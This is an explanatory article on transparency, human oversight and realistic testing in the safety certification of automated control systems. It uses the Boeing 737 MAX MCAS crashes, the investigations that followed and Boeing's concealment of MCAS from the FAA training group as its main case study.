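# Transparency, Human Oversight and Realistic Testing as Safety Requirements for Automated Control Systems

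## How an automated control system is accepted as safe

An automated control system reads sensors, decides by fixed or learned rules, and moves a physical device without waiting for a human command each time. Examples include autopilots, anti-lock brakes, lift doors and factory robots. Such a system can hurt people by acting wrongly or by failing to act, so for the riskier kinds, regulators require the manufacturer to show with evidence that the system is safe enough, and someone else has to accept that evidence. Three requirements are common in this process: that the people who use and regulate the system know what it does (transparency), that a person can supervise it and step in (human oversight), and that the manufacturer tests it under the conditions of actual use (realistic testing). Civil aviation has documented its version of the process in great detail. The main case here is MCAS,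 a flight-control function involved in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

### The control loop

Automatic emergency braking in a car is an example of an automated control system. A radar behind the grille measures the distance to whatever is ahead and how fast the gap is closing. If the gap will close within a second or so, a computer signals an actuator, here a pump in the brake circuit, to press the pads against the discs. The car slows, the radar measures the new gap, and the computer checks it, many times a second. Engineers call this a loop because the effect of each action comes back as the next measurement. The driver supervises from outside the loop. She can see the road and feel the car slow down, and in most designs she can override the brakes with the accelerator or the steering wheel.

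The control loop responds to bad data in the same way as good data. If the radar mistakes an overhead sign for a stopped lorry, the computer applies its rule correctly and the car brakes hard on an empty motorway. The danger depends on the system's control authority, meaning how far, how fast and how often it may move what it controls. Brief, gentle braking startles the driver, but full braking, repeated each time she overrides it, may cause a pile-up. Safety must therefore be reassessed whenever authority increases. Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, beyond the figure in the original safety assessment, according to the Indonesian investigators' findings in the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019).

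### Who makes the case and who accepts it

Safety assurance is the evidence and argument that justify putting a system into use. The manufacturer produces most of it. The regulator, which for American aircraft is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), decides whether the design meets the safety rules, and a favourable finding is called certification. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, explains in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that the manufacturer and its suppliers perform the safety assessments, and the FAA reviews and accepts them.

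Regulators rarely have enough engineers to make every finding themselves, so many practise delegation, letting the manufacturer's own staff make some certification findings on their behalf. The practice is so ordinary that the FAA addressed a draft of its safety assessment guidance, *System Design and Analysis*, to "the Administrator's designees" as well as to manufacturers and its own engineers. Delegation puts the decision close to the people who know the design best, but their employer also has the most to gain from a favourable finding.

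Three other parties become involved once the system is in service. The operator, such as an airline or a factory owner, buys the system, maintains it and trains people to use it. The front-line user (pilot, driver, machine minder) is present when it acts. When something goes wrong, an investigator works out why. None of them took part in the original analysis, and each depends on what the manufacturer and the regulator chose to pass on.

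### From a list of functions to a failure rate

The core of an aviation safety case is the system safety assessment, a structured process for identifying the risks in a design and showing that it meets the safety requirements. The current US guidance for these assessments is the FAA's 2024 advisory circular *AC 25.1309-1B*. It describes the usual method, but manufacturers may propose others.

The work starts with a functional hazard assessment. Early in the design, analysts list every function of the aircraft and its systems and the ways each could fail, including by stopping or by acting when it should not. For the emergency brake, the list would include failing to brake before an obstacle, braking with no obstacle there, and braking on one side only. The analysts assess how each failure would affect the vehicle and the people in it, regardless of how engineers will build the system. They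 also have to consider failures together, since several that are minor or major alone may be hazardous or catastrophic in combination.

Next, the analysts grade the severity of each failure, which is called its hazard classification. The FAA defines the grades partly by the failure's effect on the crew. A minor failure slightly increases their workload. A major failure increases it significantly and reduces safety margins. A hazardous failure causes so much workload or physical distress that nobody can rely on the crew to do their tasks accurately or completely. A catastrophic failure kills several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

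The grade then determines how rare the failure must be. The limit is an average probability per flight hour over the whole life of all aircraft of the type.

| Hazard classification | Limit in the 2024 guidance | Limit in the 1988 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours; no calculation needed | May be "probable" |
| Major | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 100,000, and lower for "more severe" cases |
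| Hazardous | About 1 in 10 million | No separate grade |
| Catastrophic | About 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 1 billion |

Suppose that airlines fly 1,000 aircraft of one type for 3,000 hours each a year over 30 years, a total of 90 million flight hours. A failure that occurs as often as the major limit allows would happen about 900 times, and one at the hazardous limit about nine times. One at the catastrophic limit would have roughly a 9 per cent chance of happening at all.

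The figure of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation. According to the FAA, British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a ceiling of one in 10 million for all catastrophic system failures combined. Adding up every such failure proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred of them and gave each an equal share, one in a billion. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values because it considers the results in service acceptable. It does not treat them as accident targets, and it will not accept a calculated one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

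Engineers then have to design a system that meets the limit. Their first priority is a principle called fail-safe design, which takes precedence over the numbers. They assume that any single part will fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and make sure that this failure alone cannot be catastrophic. The usual methods include backup systems, physical separation, warnings, crew procedures and limits on how much damage a failure can do. The FAA considers any one of these seldom adequate on its own, but combining them makes the very small probabilities attainable. For example, if a hidden fault is present one time in a thousand and a second failure occurs once in a million flight hours, the two coincide about once in a billion flight hours. This multiplication is valid only if the two are independent. It is invalid if there is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several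 supposedly independent safeguards together. The FAA's examples of possible common causes now include the failure of a sensor that feeds several systems, which was not on its 1988 list.

Verification comes last, and its depth also depends on the grade. Engineers support the analysis with ground, flight or simulator tests where they judge them necessary. For a major failure, a design review and a good service record with similar equipment may be enough. A hazardous or catastrophic failure normally calls for detailed analysis, working upward from each part that could fail (failure modes and effects analysis) and downward from each accident to its possible causes (fault tree analysis). Boeing had graded unintended movement of the tail by MCAS as major in normal flight. According to the Indonesian report, as quoted by the aviation site AirInsight, this grade did not require either analysis. The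 Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports the investigators' view that the more rigorous work could have exposed significant problems in the design. A grade that is too low therefore permits more frequent failures and also removes the requirement for the analysis most likely to show that the grade is wrong.

### The ladder in 1988 and now

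When the FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017, the guidance formally in force was still its *System Design and Analysis* (1988), which graded failures only as minor, major or catastrophic. "Major" covered everything from a significant increase in workload to a crew that could no longer do its job, and the permitted rates for major failures ran from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. The FAA expected the worse major failures to be rarer but set no figure for them, and told manufacturers to agree on one with the certification office.

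European regulators had kept a separate "hazardous" grade all along. The FAA added it to the American rule with *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect on 26 September 2024. Practice had changed earlier, because an unreleased 2002 draft of the guidance circulated widely and both the FAA and its European counterpart accepted manufacturers' proposals to work to it, according to Wikipedia's *AC 25.1309-1*. The NTSB also lists "hazardous" among the grades alongside the one that Boeing chose for MCAS, so the rule's old wording is a poor explanation for that choice. Boeing could have chosen the higher grade but did not think the failure deserved it, because of what it expected pilots to do.

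### What the argument takes for granted

Analysts assign a probability to a valve failure but not to a pilot's error. The FAA held in 1988, and still holds, that nobody can usefully put a probability on crew error. Analysts instead judge whether the crew would have enough warning and could correct the failure without exceptional skill or strength, and without neglecting other safety tasks. If so, the manufacturer may take "credit" for the correction, and the analysis then assumes that the crew will make it.

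Assuming that the crew will respond correctly to a fault can greatly change the result of a safety assessment. For example, a sensor fault might occur once in a million flight hours and destroy the aircraft unless the crew responds. If analysts count on that response, they might grade the fault as major, and it would pass with a tenfold margin. But if one crew in twenty responds too late, the fault will destroy an aircraft every 20 million flight hours on average, which is fifty times the rate allowed for catastrophic failures, even though every component performs as the analysts predicted.

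Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded movement, act at once to relieve the forces on the controls, and follow the procedure they had memorised. The company told the NTSB that it used these assumptions for flight controls on all its models. In the MCAS analysis, pilots had three seconds to respond correctly, the Los Angeles Times reported. The assumptions were consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance, but they did not match what the crews did on the two accident flights or on the Lion Air flight just before the first accident.

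Other assumptions concern what people know. A procedure helps only if the crew has learned it and can tell when to use it. Others concern operating conditions, such as the weather, the state of the sensors, and whether mechanics maintain the system as the manual prescribes. In its current circular, the FAA calls any analysis "only as accurate as the assumptions, data, and analytical techniques it uses", and asks manufacturers to identify and justify all of these. If they cannot validate a critical assumption, they should add a margin to the design or the analysis, or show that the conclusion holds even if the assumption is wrong. The NTSB had recommended similar guidance in 2014, three years before the 737 MAX entered service.

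The FAA has also become stricter about relying on crew responses. A manufacturer that does so should now verify that the system gives the warning, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. It should also consider what happens if the crew acts late or does nothing. Crew action may reduce the effects of a failure but should not replace adequate design. Manufacturers still have a good deal of room for judgement. They can do much of the verification by consulting pilots and human-factors specialists, testing only where a complex situation may need it.

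### Transparency, oversight and realistic testing

Transparency means giving operators, regulators and investigators the information they need about what a system does, when it acts and how it fails. This lets people other than the designer check the design's assumptions. An airline that knows a function exists can ask whether its pilots have trained for its failure, and a regulator that learns a system has been given more control authority can ask whether the old hazard classification still applies. Publishing source code would meet few of these needs, since most of these people could not use it.

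Meaningful human oversight is supervision by a person who has the information, time, skill and power to change the outcome. In a safety assessment, it may be part of what makes a design count as safe rather than an extra layer of protection, because assessors already count on the overseer's success when they classify the hazard. If the overseer lacks the information, time, skill or power, the classification is wrong. Automation also changes the job that it leaves to people. The FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a page on flight-deck human factors, observes that automatic systems have reduced or eliminated some types of pilot error and introduced others.

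Realistic-condition testing means trying the whole system with typical users, real faults and the surroundings of actual use. It is the most direct way to find out whether the assumptions hold, but choosing typical users is difficult. A company test pilot who knows which failure is coming is a poor guide to how an airline crew will respond on an ordinary flight. Aircraft makers accept the principle, and their trade body, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), calls the inclusion of representative end users a core best practice in *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025). Practice was less settled when GAMA reviewed the recommendations that followed the two accidents. GAMA (2023) named crew assumptions, pilot response time and the choice of representative pilots among twelve topics for its own recommendations.

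## What MCAS did and how two aircraft were lost

### Why the 737 MAX had the function

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing fitted it with larger engines in redesigned casings. According to the NTSB, early testing and analysis showed that the engines and casings pushed the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift, so this upward push moves the aircraft closer to a stall.

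The handling rules require that the pilot need more force on the control column for a harder manoeuvre, and that the force increase enough to limit the risk of pulling too far. Boeing studied several remedies, changed the aerodynamics and added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). At a high angle of attack, MCAS tilted the tail to push the nose down, which reduced the pitch-up tendency and made the column heavier to pull.

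A 737 pilot controls pitch mainly with the column, which moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tail. Pilots can also tilt the whole horizontal stabilizer to trim the aircraft, which means setting the tail so that the nose stays where they want it without constant force on the column. They do this with electric switches on the control wheel or by turning a large wheel by hand. A cockpit scale shows the stabilizer's position in units of one degree, from 0 (fully nose-down) to about 17 (fully nose-up). Two cutout switches disconnect the electric motor that moves the stabilizer.

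### The original logic

The details come from KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's final report on the first crash. As Boeing originally delivered it, MCAS worked as follows:

1. The pilots are flying by hand, with the autopilot off and the wing flaps fully retracted.
2. One of two flight control computers is in charge for that flight. It reads the angle of attack from the sensor on its own side of the nose.
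3. If the reading exceeds a threshold, which varies with speed, the computer moves the stabilizer nose-down. The size of the movement depends on the angle of attack and the speed.
4. When the reading falls back far enough, the computer returns the stabilizer to its original position.
5. The pilot can stop or reverse the movement at any time with the electric trim switches. If the reading is still high five seconds after the pilot's trim input ends, the computer issues a new nose-down command.

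When the aircraft was really approaching a stall, MCAS lowered the nose, the angle-of-attack reading fell and the stabilizer returned. If the sensor was stuck at a high value, the reading never fell, so MCAS repeated its nose-down commands for as long as the flaps stayed up and the pilots kept trimming. The computer did not compare its sensor with the one on the other side of the aircraft. Boeing added that check after the accidents.

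Boeing included the fifth step because it assumed pilots would use the switches to return the aircraft completely to neutral trim, so that each new command would start from a safe position. If pilots corrected only part of the movement, the uncorrected movement would add up, because MCAS had a limit on how far each command could move the stabilizer but no limit on the total. For example, if a 737 took off with the stabilizer at 5.6 units, two full commands of 2.5 degrees with no correction between them would leave it at 0.6, close to the nose-down stop.

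Boeing also had to change an older safeguard. On other 737s, pulling back on the column cuts off nose-down electric trim. MCAS had to move the stabilizer nose-down while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled that cutoff whenever MCAS was active. Pulling back when the nose dropped could still raise the elevators, but it no longer stopped the stabilizer from moving.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

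Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed wind-up turns, in which the pilot steadily tightens the turn and the angle of attack increases. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing decided to use MCAS at low speed as well, to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall with the wings level and the flaps up. A tail surface produces less force in slower air, so it has to move further for the same effect. The increase in the limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees therefore applied at low speeds, including those of the climb after take-off. KNKT gives the new high-speed limit as 0.65 degrees.

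Boeing reviewed the hazard classification after this change and kept it at "major". Its engineers reasoned that an unwanted movement was most serious at high speed, where the limit had barely changed. This reasoning may have been sound for the case Boeing assessed, a single movement starting from a trimmed aircraft, but it did not cover a series of movements, each starting from where an incomplete correction had left the stabilizer.

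The FAA later asked a panel from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and its own staff to examine the certification. In the covering letter to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel's chair said MCAS had evolved from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". He asked, without answering, whether poor communication was partly why nobody had dealt with the consequences. The panel found that the process under the rule for modified versions of existing aircraft had been followed. It also found that this process worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects, how systems interact, or human factors.

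### A replacement sensor

The Lion Air aircraft was about two months old when the captain's speed and altitude displays began to fail intermittently on 26 October 2018. Engineers in Manado and Denpasar ran self-tests, reset circuit breakers and repeatedly released the aircraft to fly. On 28 October an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor, which turned out to have a wiring break that came and went with temperature. The aircraft's computers could recognise the old sensor's faulty data as invalid, but the replacement produced plausible data that were wrong by about 21 degrees.

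Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, had overhauled the replacement sensor a year earlier. Each sensor contains two devices that measure the angle of its vane. One feeds the stall warning, and the other feeds the air-data unit that supplies MCAS. Investigators showed that if a technician left a switch on one measuring instrument in the wrong position, both devices could be set with the same error, and the final tests would not reveal it. KNKT treats this as a possible explanation. If it is right, the two measurements were wrong because of a single mistake, which makes this a common-cause failure.

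The engineer in Denpasar was supposed to test the sensor after fitting it, by moving the vane to three positions and reading the result on a computer. Investigators repeated the test on another 737 MAX with a deliberately misaligned sensor, and the test exposed the misalignment. The engineer had not written down any readings. Some of the photographs offered as evidence were not of the accident aircraft, and another showed a time before the new sensor had arrived. The investigators could not establish whether anyone had done the test properly, PBS reported.

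### Three flights

| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 28 October 2018 | 29 October 2018 | 10 March 2019 |
| Gap between the two sensors | About 21 degrees | About 21 degrees | About 59 degrees |
| Cutout switches | Used, reversed, used again | Not used | Used, later reversed |
| Outcome | Landed | All 189 aboard died | All 157 aboard died |

Lion Air 043 left Denpasar for Jakarta that evening with 182 passengers. A third pilot, qualified on the 737 MAX, was travelling in the spare cockpit seat. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of an approaching stall, activated and continued for the entire flight. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings also differed from the first officer's. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for ten seconds.

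The crew trimmed the nose back up, and the same thing happened several more times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then used the cutout switches, and the movement stopped. When he restored the power, the problem came back almost immediately, so he cut the power again. The pilots trimmed with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight and landed in Jakarta.

In the maintenance log, the crew reported the disagreeing speeds and altitudes and a warning light for the control-feel system, but not the stick shaker or the runaway stabilizer. Engineers in Jakarta flushed part of the air-data system, cleaned an electrical connector, got satisfactory test results and released the aircraft at 2.30 a.m. They had followed up the logged symptoms, which did not lead them to the new sensor.

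**Lion Air 610** took off less than four hours later with a different crew. The captain had about 6,000 flying hours and the first officer about 5,200. The stick shaker started again, and the first officer asked air traffic control what altitude the radar display showed. When the flaps retracted, MCAS ran for ten seconds and moved the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The captain almost immediately asked for the flaps to be extended again. MCAS could not operate with the flaps extended, so it stayed inactive for about two minutes, until the crew retracted them again. The voice recorder captured no discussion of that decision.

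Over the next six and a half minutes, the flight recorder logged at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up trim inputs from the pilots. For most of this time, the captain countered the nose-down commands, bringing the stabilizer back above five units with each correction. Meanwhile, the first officer spent more than a minute finding the unreliable airspeed checklist, which the captain had asked for. He then read it aloud between calls from controllers giving the flight new headings. That checklist covers false speed readings, so it did not direct the pilots to the cutout switches.

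The captain then asked the first officer to take over the controls. The published transcript contains no mention of the trimming the captain had been doing. The first officer made shorter trim corrections than the captain had, and the stabilizer went from 5.4 units to 0.3 in about 45 seconds. Near the end, he was pulling on the column with 93 pounds (42 kilograms) of force. The certification rules allow at most 75 pounds for a short two-handed pull and 10 pounds for a sustained one. The recording stopped 66 seconds after the captain's request.

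On 7 November the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual, instructing 737 MAX crews to use the runaway-stabilizer procedure under certain conditions. In that procedure the pilots hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle, set the cutout switches and trim by hand.

Ethiopian 302 left Addis Ababa four months later. Its captain was 29 and had about 8,100 flying hours, 103 of them on the 737 MAX. The first officer was 25 and had 361 total hours. The following account is from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). Seconds after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one gave about 15. The stick shaker started. The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot, and on the third attempt it stayed on for 32 seconds. After it disconnected,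 the flaps finished retracting and MCAS ran for nine seconds, moving the stabilizer from 4.6 to 2.1 units.

The captain pulled with about 90 pounds of force and trimmed nose-up for two seconds, which recovered only 0.2 units. Five seconds later MCAS ran again. The captain then trimmed for nine seconds, long enough to cancel the second command but not the first, and stopped after the ground-proximity warnings cleared. The first officer twice suggested the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. The crew used the switches about 38 seconds after MCAS first activated, and the stabilizer did not move when the computer issued a third command.

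The cutout had stopped MCAS from moving the stabilizer, but it had also disconnected the pilots' electric trim, and the stabilizer was still at 2.3 units. Over the next two and a half minutes, the crew had to pull with an average force of 94 pounds to hold the nose up. The first officer tried to trim by hand and reported that it was not working. The engines had stayed near take-off power, and the speed rose past the aircraft's limit of 340 knots. The pilots nevertheless climbed to about 6,200 feet above the airfield and turned back towards it.

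They then switched the electric trim back on. The recorder shows two very brief nose-up inputs, too short to move the stabilizer noticeably. Five seconds later MCAS activated for the fourth time and moved the stabilizer to 1.0. The nose dropped eight degrees in three and a half seconds, and the aircraft was diving at about 500 knots when the recording ended.

### What the investigators concluded

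KNKT, the Indonesian investigating agency, found fault with almost everyone involved. According to PBS, its chairman said that the "design and certification of this feature was inadequate" and that the flight manual and pilot training had left MCAS out. The Los Angeles Times reported the agency's criticism that MCAS relied too heavily on one sensor, and its findings about that sensor's calibration. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, counts nine contributing factors and summarises the agency as concluding that Boeing set off a chain of events that would not have ended in a crash without other failures. KNKT made safety recommendations to seven organisations: Boeing, Lion Air, its maintenance company, the Florida repair shop, Indonesia's air traffic control provider and the two countries' regulators.

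KNKT also reviewed the pilots' training records. Instructors had noted for years that the first officer had trouble with manual flying and situational awareness, and in 2017 one wrote that he had a "wrong concept" of stall recovery. The captain had passed all his checks, but in 2018 an assessor had asked him to communicate more clearly in emergencies. These remarks fit what happened on the flight, but Lion Air had assessed both men and kept them flying, so a safety case for an airliner had to allow for crews like this one.

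The Ethiopian investigators concentrated on the aircraft. They said the probable cause was "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs from the MCAS" after a false sensor reading, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. Africanews (2022) reported that the head of the investigation also blamed Boeing for not disclosing the problems with MCAS early enough.

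The US investigators objected that this account left out a great deal. NTSB (2022), a news release issued within days, said that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. The Ethiopian bureau had not included the US investigators' comments in its report, so they took the unusual step of publishing them separately. NTSB (2023), issued that January, raised concerns about several of the findings. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, also questioned the findings and suggested amendments, according to Key.Aero.

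Both main parties had a stake in the case, as the Ethiopian bureau answers to the country's transport ministry and the NTSB represented the country that designed and built the aircraft. The criticism from France's BEA, which had read out both flight recorders and helped analyse the data, therefore deserves some weight.

The recorded data support the American complaint in several respects. The captain stopped trimming while the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and the crew left the engines near take-off power and barely used the electric trim after restoring it. The crew of Lion Air 043 had faced the same kind of fault and landed safely, so any explanation of why Ethiopian 302 crashed must include its crew's actions.

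But the same data make it hard to treat the pilots as an independent cause. They recognised the problem and used the cutout switches in well under a minute, while the stick shaker and ground-proximity warnings were active. The engine power was also partly connected to the false reading. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau found that the automatic throttle had stopped receiving valid commands because the two sides' airspeeds disagreed, and the crew received no explicit alert.

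Simulator sessions that KNKT and others held in December 2018, after the first crash, help separate the two effects. With a false sensor reading but the flaps out, which kept MCAS inactive, pilots returned to land without significant difficulty. With MCAS active, flying was harder, but pilots could control the aircraft if they countered each MCAS command with the trim switches, and the runaway-stabilizer procedure solved the problem. When they trimmed too briefly, as on Lion Air 610, they could not hold altitude. Because these pilots knew what to expect, the sessions do not show how a surprised crew would perform. They suggest that MCAS turned a manageable sensor fault into an emergency, and that the outcome depended on how fully and how soon the pilots trimmed. The Ethiopian finding therefore correctly identifies the origin of the emergency, but the explanation should go further, as the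 NTSB argues.

### Where the sequence could have broken

Disclosing MCAS could have helped at two points before the Lion Air crash. If the crew of flight 043 had known that MCAS existed and depended on the new sensor, they would have had a reason to log the stabilizer's behaviour, and the engineers in Jakarta would have had a reason to check the sensor. The next morning, the captain of flight 610 had the flaps out for about two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. If he had known that MCAS worked only with the flaps up, he could have left them out and returned to Jakarta.

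Human oversight came closest to succeeding on Ethiopian 302, where the pilots found the right switches to cut power to the electric trim but used them while the aircraft was still out of trim. They needed to know to restore the trim electrically first, and they needed enough time to do it. On Lion Air 610, the captain's trim corrections were keeping the aircraft in the air, and the first officer needed to hear about them before taking over.

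A proper check of the vane in Denpasar would have kept a misaligned sensor off the aircraft. Testing could also have exposed the flaw in the MCAS design years earlier. In its simulator evaluations, Boeing moved the stabilizer directly and did not simulate the false sensor reading, which would have set off the stick shaker and other alerts at the same time. A simulation with that false reading, repeated MCAS commands and an ordinary airline crew would have tested Boeing's assumptions about pilots before the aircraft carried passengers.

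## What operators and regulators must be told, before use and during it

The two Lion Air crews' manual did not describe MCAS, and no cockpit indication showed that it was operating. The log entry available to the engineers who met the first flight in Jakarta left out the stabilizer's movements. People need documents before they use a system, indications while it runs and records afterwards, because they make different decisions at each point.

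| | Who needs it | What they need to know | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents before use | Regulator | What the function is for, its current control authority, how it fails | Whether to certify it and how much training to require |
| | Operator | When it acts, what a failure looks like, how to maintain it | How to train staff and what to check |
| Indications during use | Front-line user | What the system is doing and whether its data are sound | Whether to let it continue, correct it or switch it off |
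| Records afterwards | Maintenance staff, next user | What happened and how the last user coped | Whether the machine can go back into service |
| | Investigator, regulator | A complete account of the event | Whether others of the same type can stay in use |

### How MCAS left the manual

Before an American airline can fly a new version of an airliner, the FAA decides whether the design meets the airworthiness standards and how much extra training pilots of the previous version need. Groups with separate reporting lines make the two decisions. The Aircraft Evaluation Group decides the training, grades it from Level A to Level E, and publishes its decision in a Flight Standardization Board report. Level B generally means a few hours at a computer or tablet, while Level D generally means training in a full-flight simulator. A simulator costs millions of dollars, and the airline loses revenue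 while its pilots are away training.

Boeing wanted no more than Level B for the 737 MAX. Its agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice includes a statement of facts, which Boeing accepted as true, describing how it got Level B. In December 2014, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the aircraft, whose team supplied information to the training group, wrote that he would take the blame for costing the company "tens of millions of dollars" if Level B were lost.

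In June 2015 he and colleagues told the training group that MCAS could operate only in high-speed wind-up turns, which was correct at the time. On 30 March 2016 he asked by email whether Boeing could take MCAS out of the crew manual and the training material. He called the function "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning that pilots would not notice it. That same month Boeing decided to extend MCAS to low speeds, widening its range from Mach 0.6–0.8 to Mach 0.2–0.8 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound). The new range covers almost everything an airliner does, including flight soon after take-off. The training group did not know about the extension when it provisionally granted Level B in August.

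The chief technical pilot learned of the change by accident on 15 November 2016, when MCAS operated at low speed during a simulator session. He told a colleague in a chat message that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", and the colleague replied that nobody had told them. Boeing's own engineers had therefore gone months without telling the team that briefed the training group.

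The team then kept the information to itself. Within days the FAA sent Boeing a draft of the training report, and the chief technical pilot proposed deleting a reference to MCAS because it was "outside normal operating envelope". He repeated the request in January 2017. The final report, published that July, required Level B training and did not mention MCAS. Manufacturers must include information from this report in the manuals and training material for US airlines, so those also omitted MCAS.

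The Joint Authorities Technical Review similarly concluded that the board was not fully aware of MCAS, and could not properly assess training needs, because the draft crew manual no longer described the function. The panel also found that the FAA's guidance did not match its rule. The rule required all normal and emergency procedures to appear in the Airplane Flight Manual, which the FAA approves, but the guidance let Boeing put most of them in a separate crew operating manual, which Boeing could change without FAA approval. The panel recommended a documented process for deciding what goes into each manual.

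### What the regulator could see

The US transport department's Inspector General, who audits the FAA, found that FAA employees involved in flight tests knew MCAS had changed. Certification engineers and the staff who approve pilot training told his office that they did not know, Courthouse News reported. According to AIN (2020), he also faulted Boeing for failing to submit certification documents on the changes, including the large increase in how far MCAS could lower the nose. Boeing's statement of facts says the company disclosed the wider speed range to FAA airworthiness staff. The accounts are compatible if most of those staff worked on flight tests.

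The Joint Authorities Technical Review described the same problem at the FAA. The agency received information about MCAS in fragments, spread across disconnected groups, so its implications were hard to recognise. The panel believed that fully informed FAA engineers would probably have asked for an issue paper, a document in which the regulator and the manufacturer settle how to handle an unusual design. MCAS was unusual because it used the stabilizer to change how heavy the control column felt, a use the regulations did not address. The panel thought an issue paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators. Pilots on both accident flights faced this problem while pulling with more than 90 pounds of force.

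The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing also had not consistently updated the system safety assessment and the functional hazard assessment as MCAS changed, and had not identified the possible effects on crew workload. In the documents it submitted, Boeing never evaluated MCAS as one complete function. It also did not identify MCAS as subject to the rule on equipment that flight crews use, so nobody assessed it under that rule. An engineer could have read any one of these documents without learning that a single sensor could trigger repeated 2.5-degree movements. Seeing those facts together on one page would have led an engineer to ask what happens when the sensor sticks.

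By March 2017 the FAA had delegated all 91 of the aircraft's certification plans to Boeing, according to The Columbian. The FAA office supervising Boeing had 42 employees to oversee 1,500 company representatives, or about 36 each, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure ran the longest congressional inquiry into the crashes. They called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" and blamed regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises.

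The Joint Authorities Technical Review held that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged. For the 737 MAX, however, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. Too few specialists took part, and some FAA engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects. The panel also heard of undue pressure on Boeing employees who were making findings on the FAA's behalf, and recommended that these employees be able to talk to FAA engineers without fear of punishment.

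In *Testimony Submitted to the Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee*, Hart (2019) expected regulators to need to delegate more in future, because they struggle to hire and keep experts in fast-moving technologies. Hart, who chaired the panel, wanted a less bureaucratic system in which regulators and those they delegate to talk more freely.

The panel's position is more persuasive, because keeping more of the work would have helped little if the FAA's engineers had still not understood the function. But the House staff have a point about how much was delegated, since every plan the FAA kept would have given an FAA engineer a reason to read the documents and ask questions. A regulator also has to understand a function before it can judge whether to delegate its review, so the manufacturer should disclose a new function, and any later increase in its authority, before that decision.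 AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports on a later Inspector General's audit, which found that a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS arose even though the FAA and Boeing had followed established processes, so stricter adherence to those processes would probably not have prevented it.

### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA's training group, and on the same day agreed to defer the prosecution for three years. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay a penalty of $243.6 million, $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families. The penalty equalled the amount Boeing had saved because pilots did not need simulator training, so on its own it took back the gain but added nothing to deter other companies.

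Prosecutors also charged the former chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner. A jury acquitted him of every charge on 23 March 2022, according to an update to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*. Boeing's admissions do not establish his guilt.

The courts have linked the deception to the deaths. In October 2022 the trial judge, Reed O'Connor, ruled that the conspiracy had directly and proximately harmed relatives of the dead, which made them crime victims in law (chronology on the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* page). The Fifth Circuit appeals court went further in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) and attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS. That explanation is too simple given the accident evidence, since the sensor fault, the design and the crews' trimming all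 contributed.

In May 2024 the department declared that Boeing had broken the agreement by not extending its anti-fraud programme to manufacturing quality. For example, some employees at its 787 factory had stamped unfinished work as complete. The FAA relies on such records when Boeing certifies an aircraft as airworthy, so the complaint was again about whether the regulator could trust what Boeing told it.

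O'Connor rejected a proposed guilty plea in December 2024. The following May, prosecutors agreed to drop the charge in return for about $1.1 billion, made up of $243.6 million in further penalties, $444.5 million for the families and $455 million of spending on compliance and safety. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. O'Connor dismissed the case that November because he believed he had no authority to refuse. He said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to Insurance Journal (2026).

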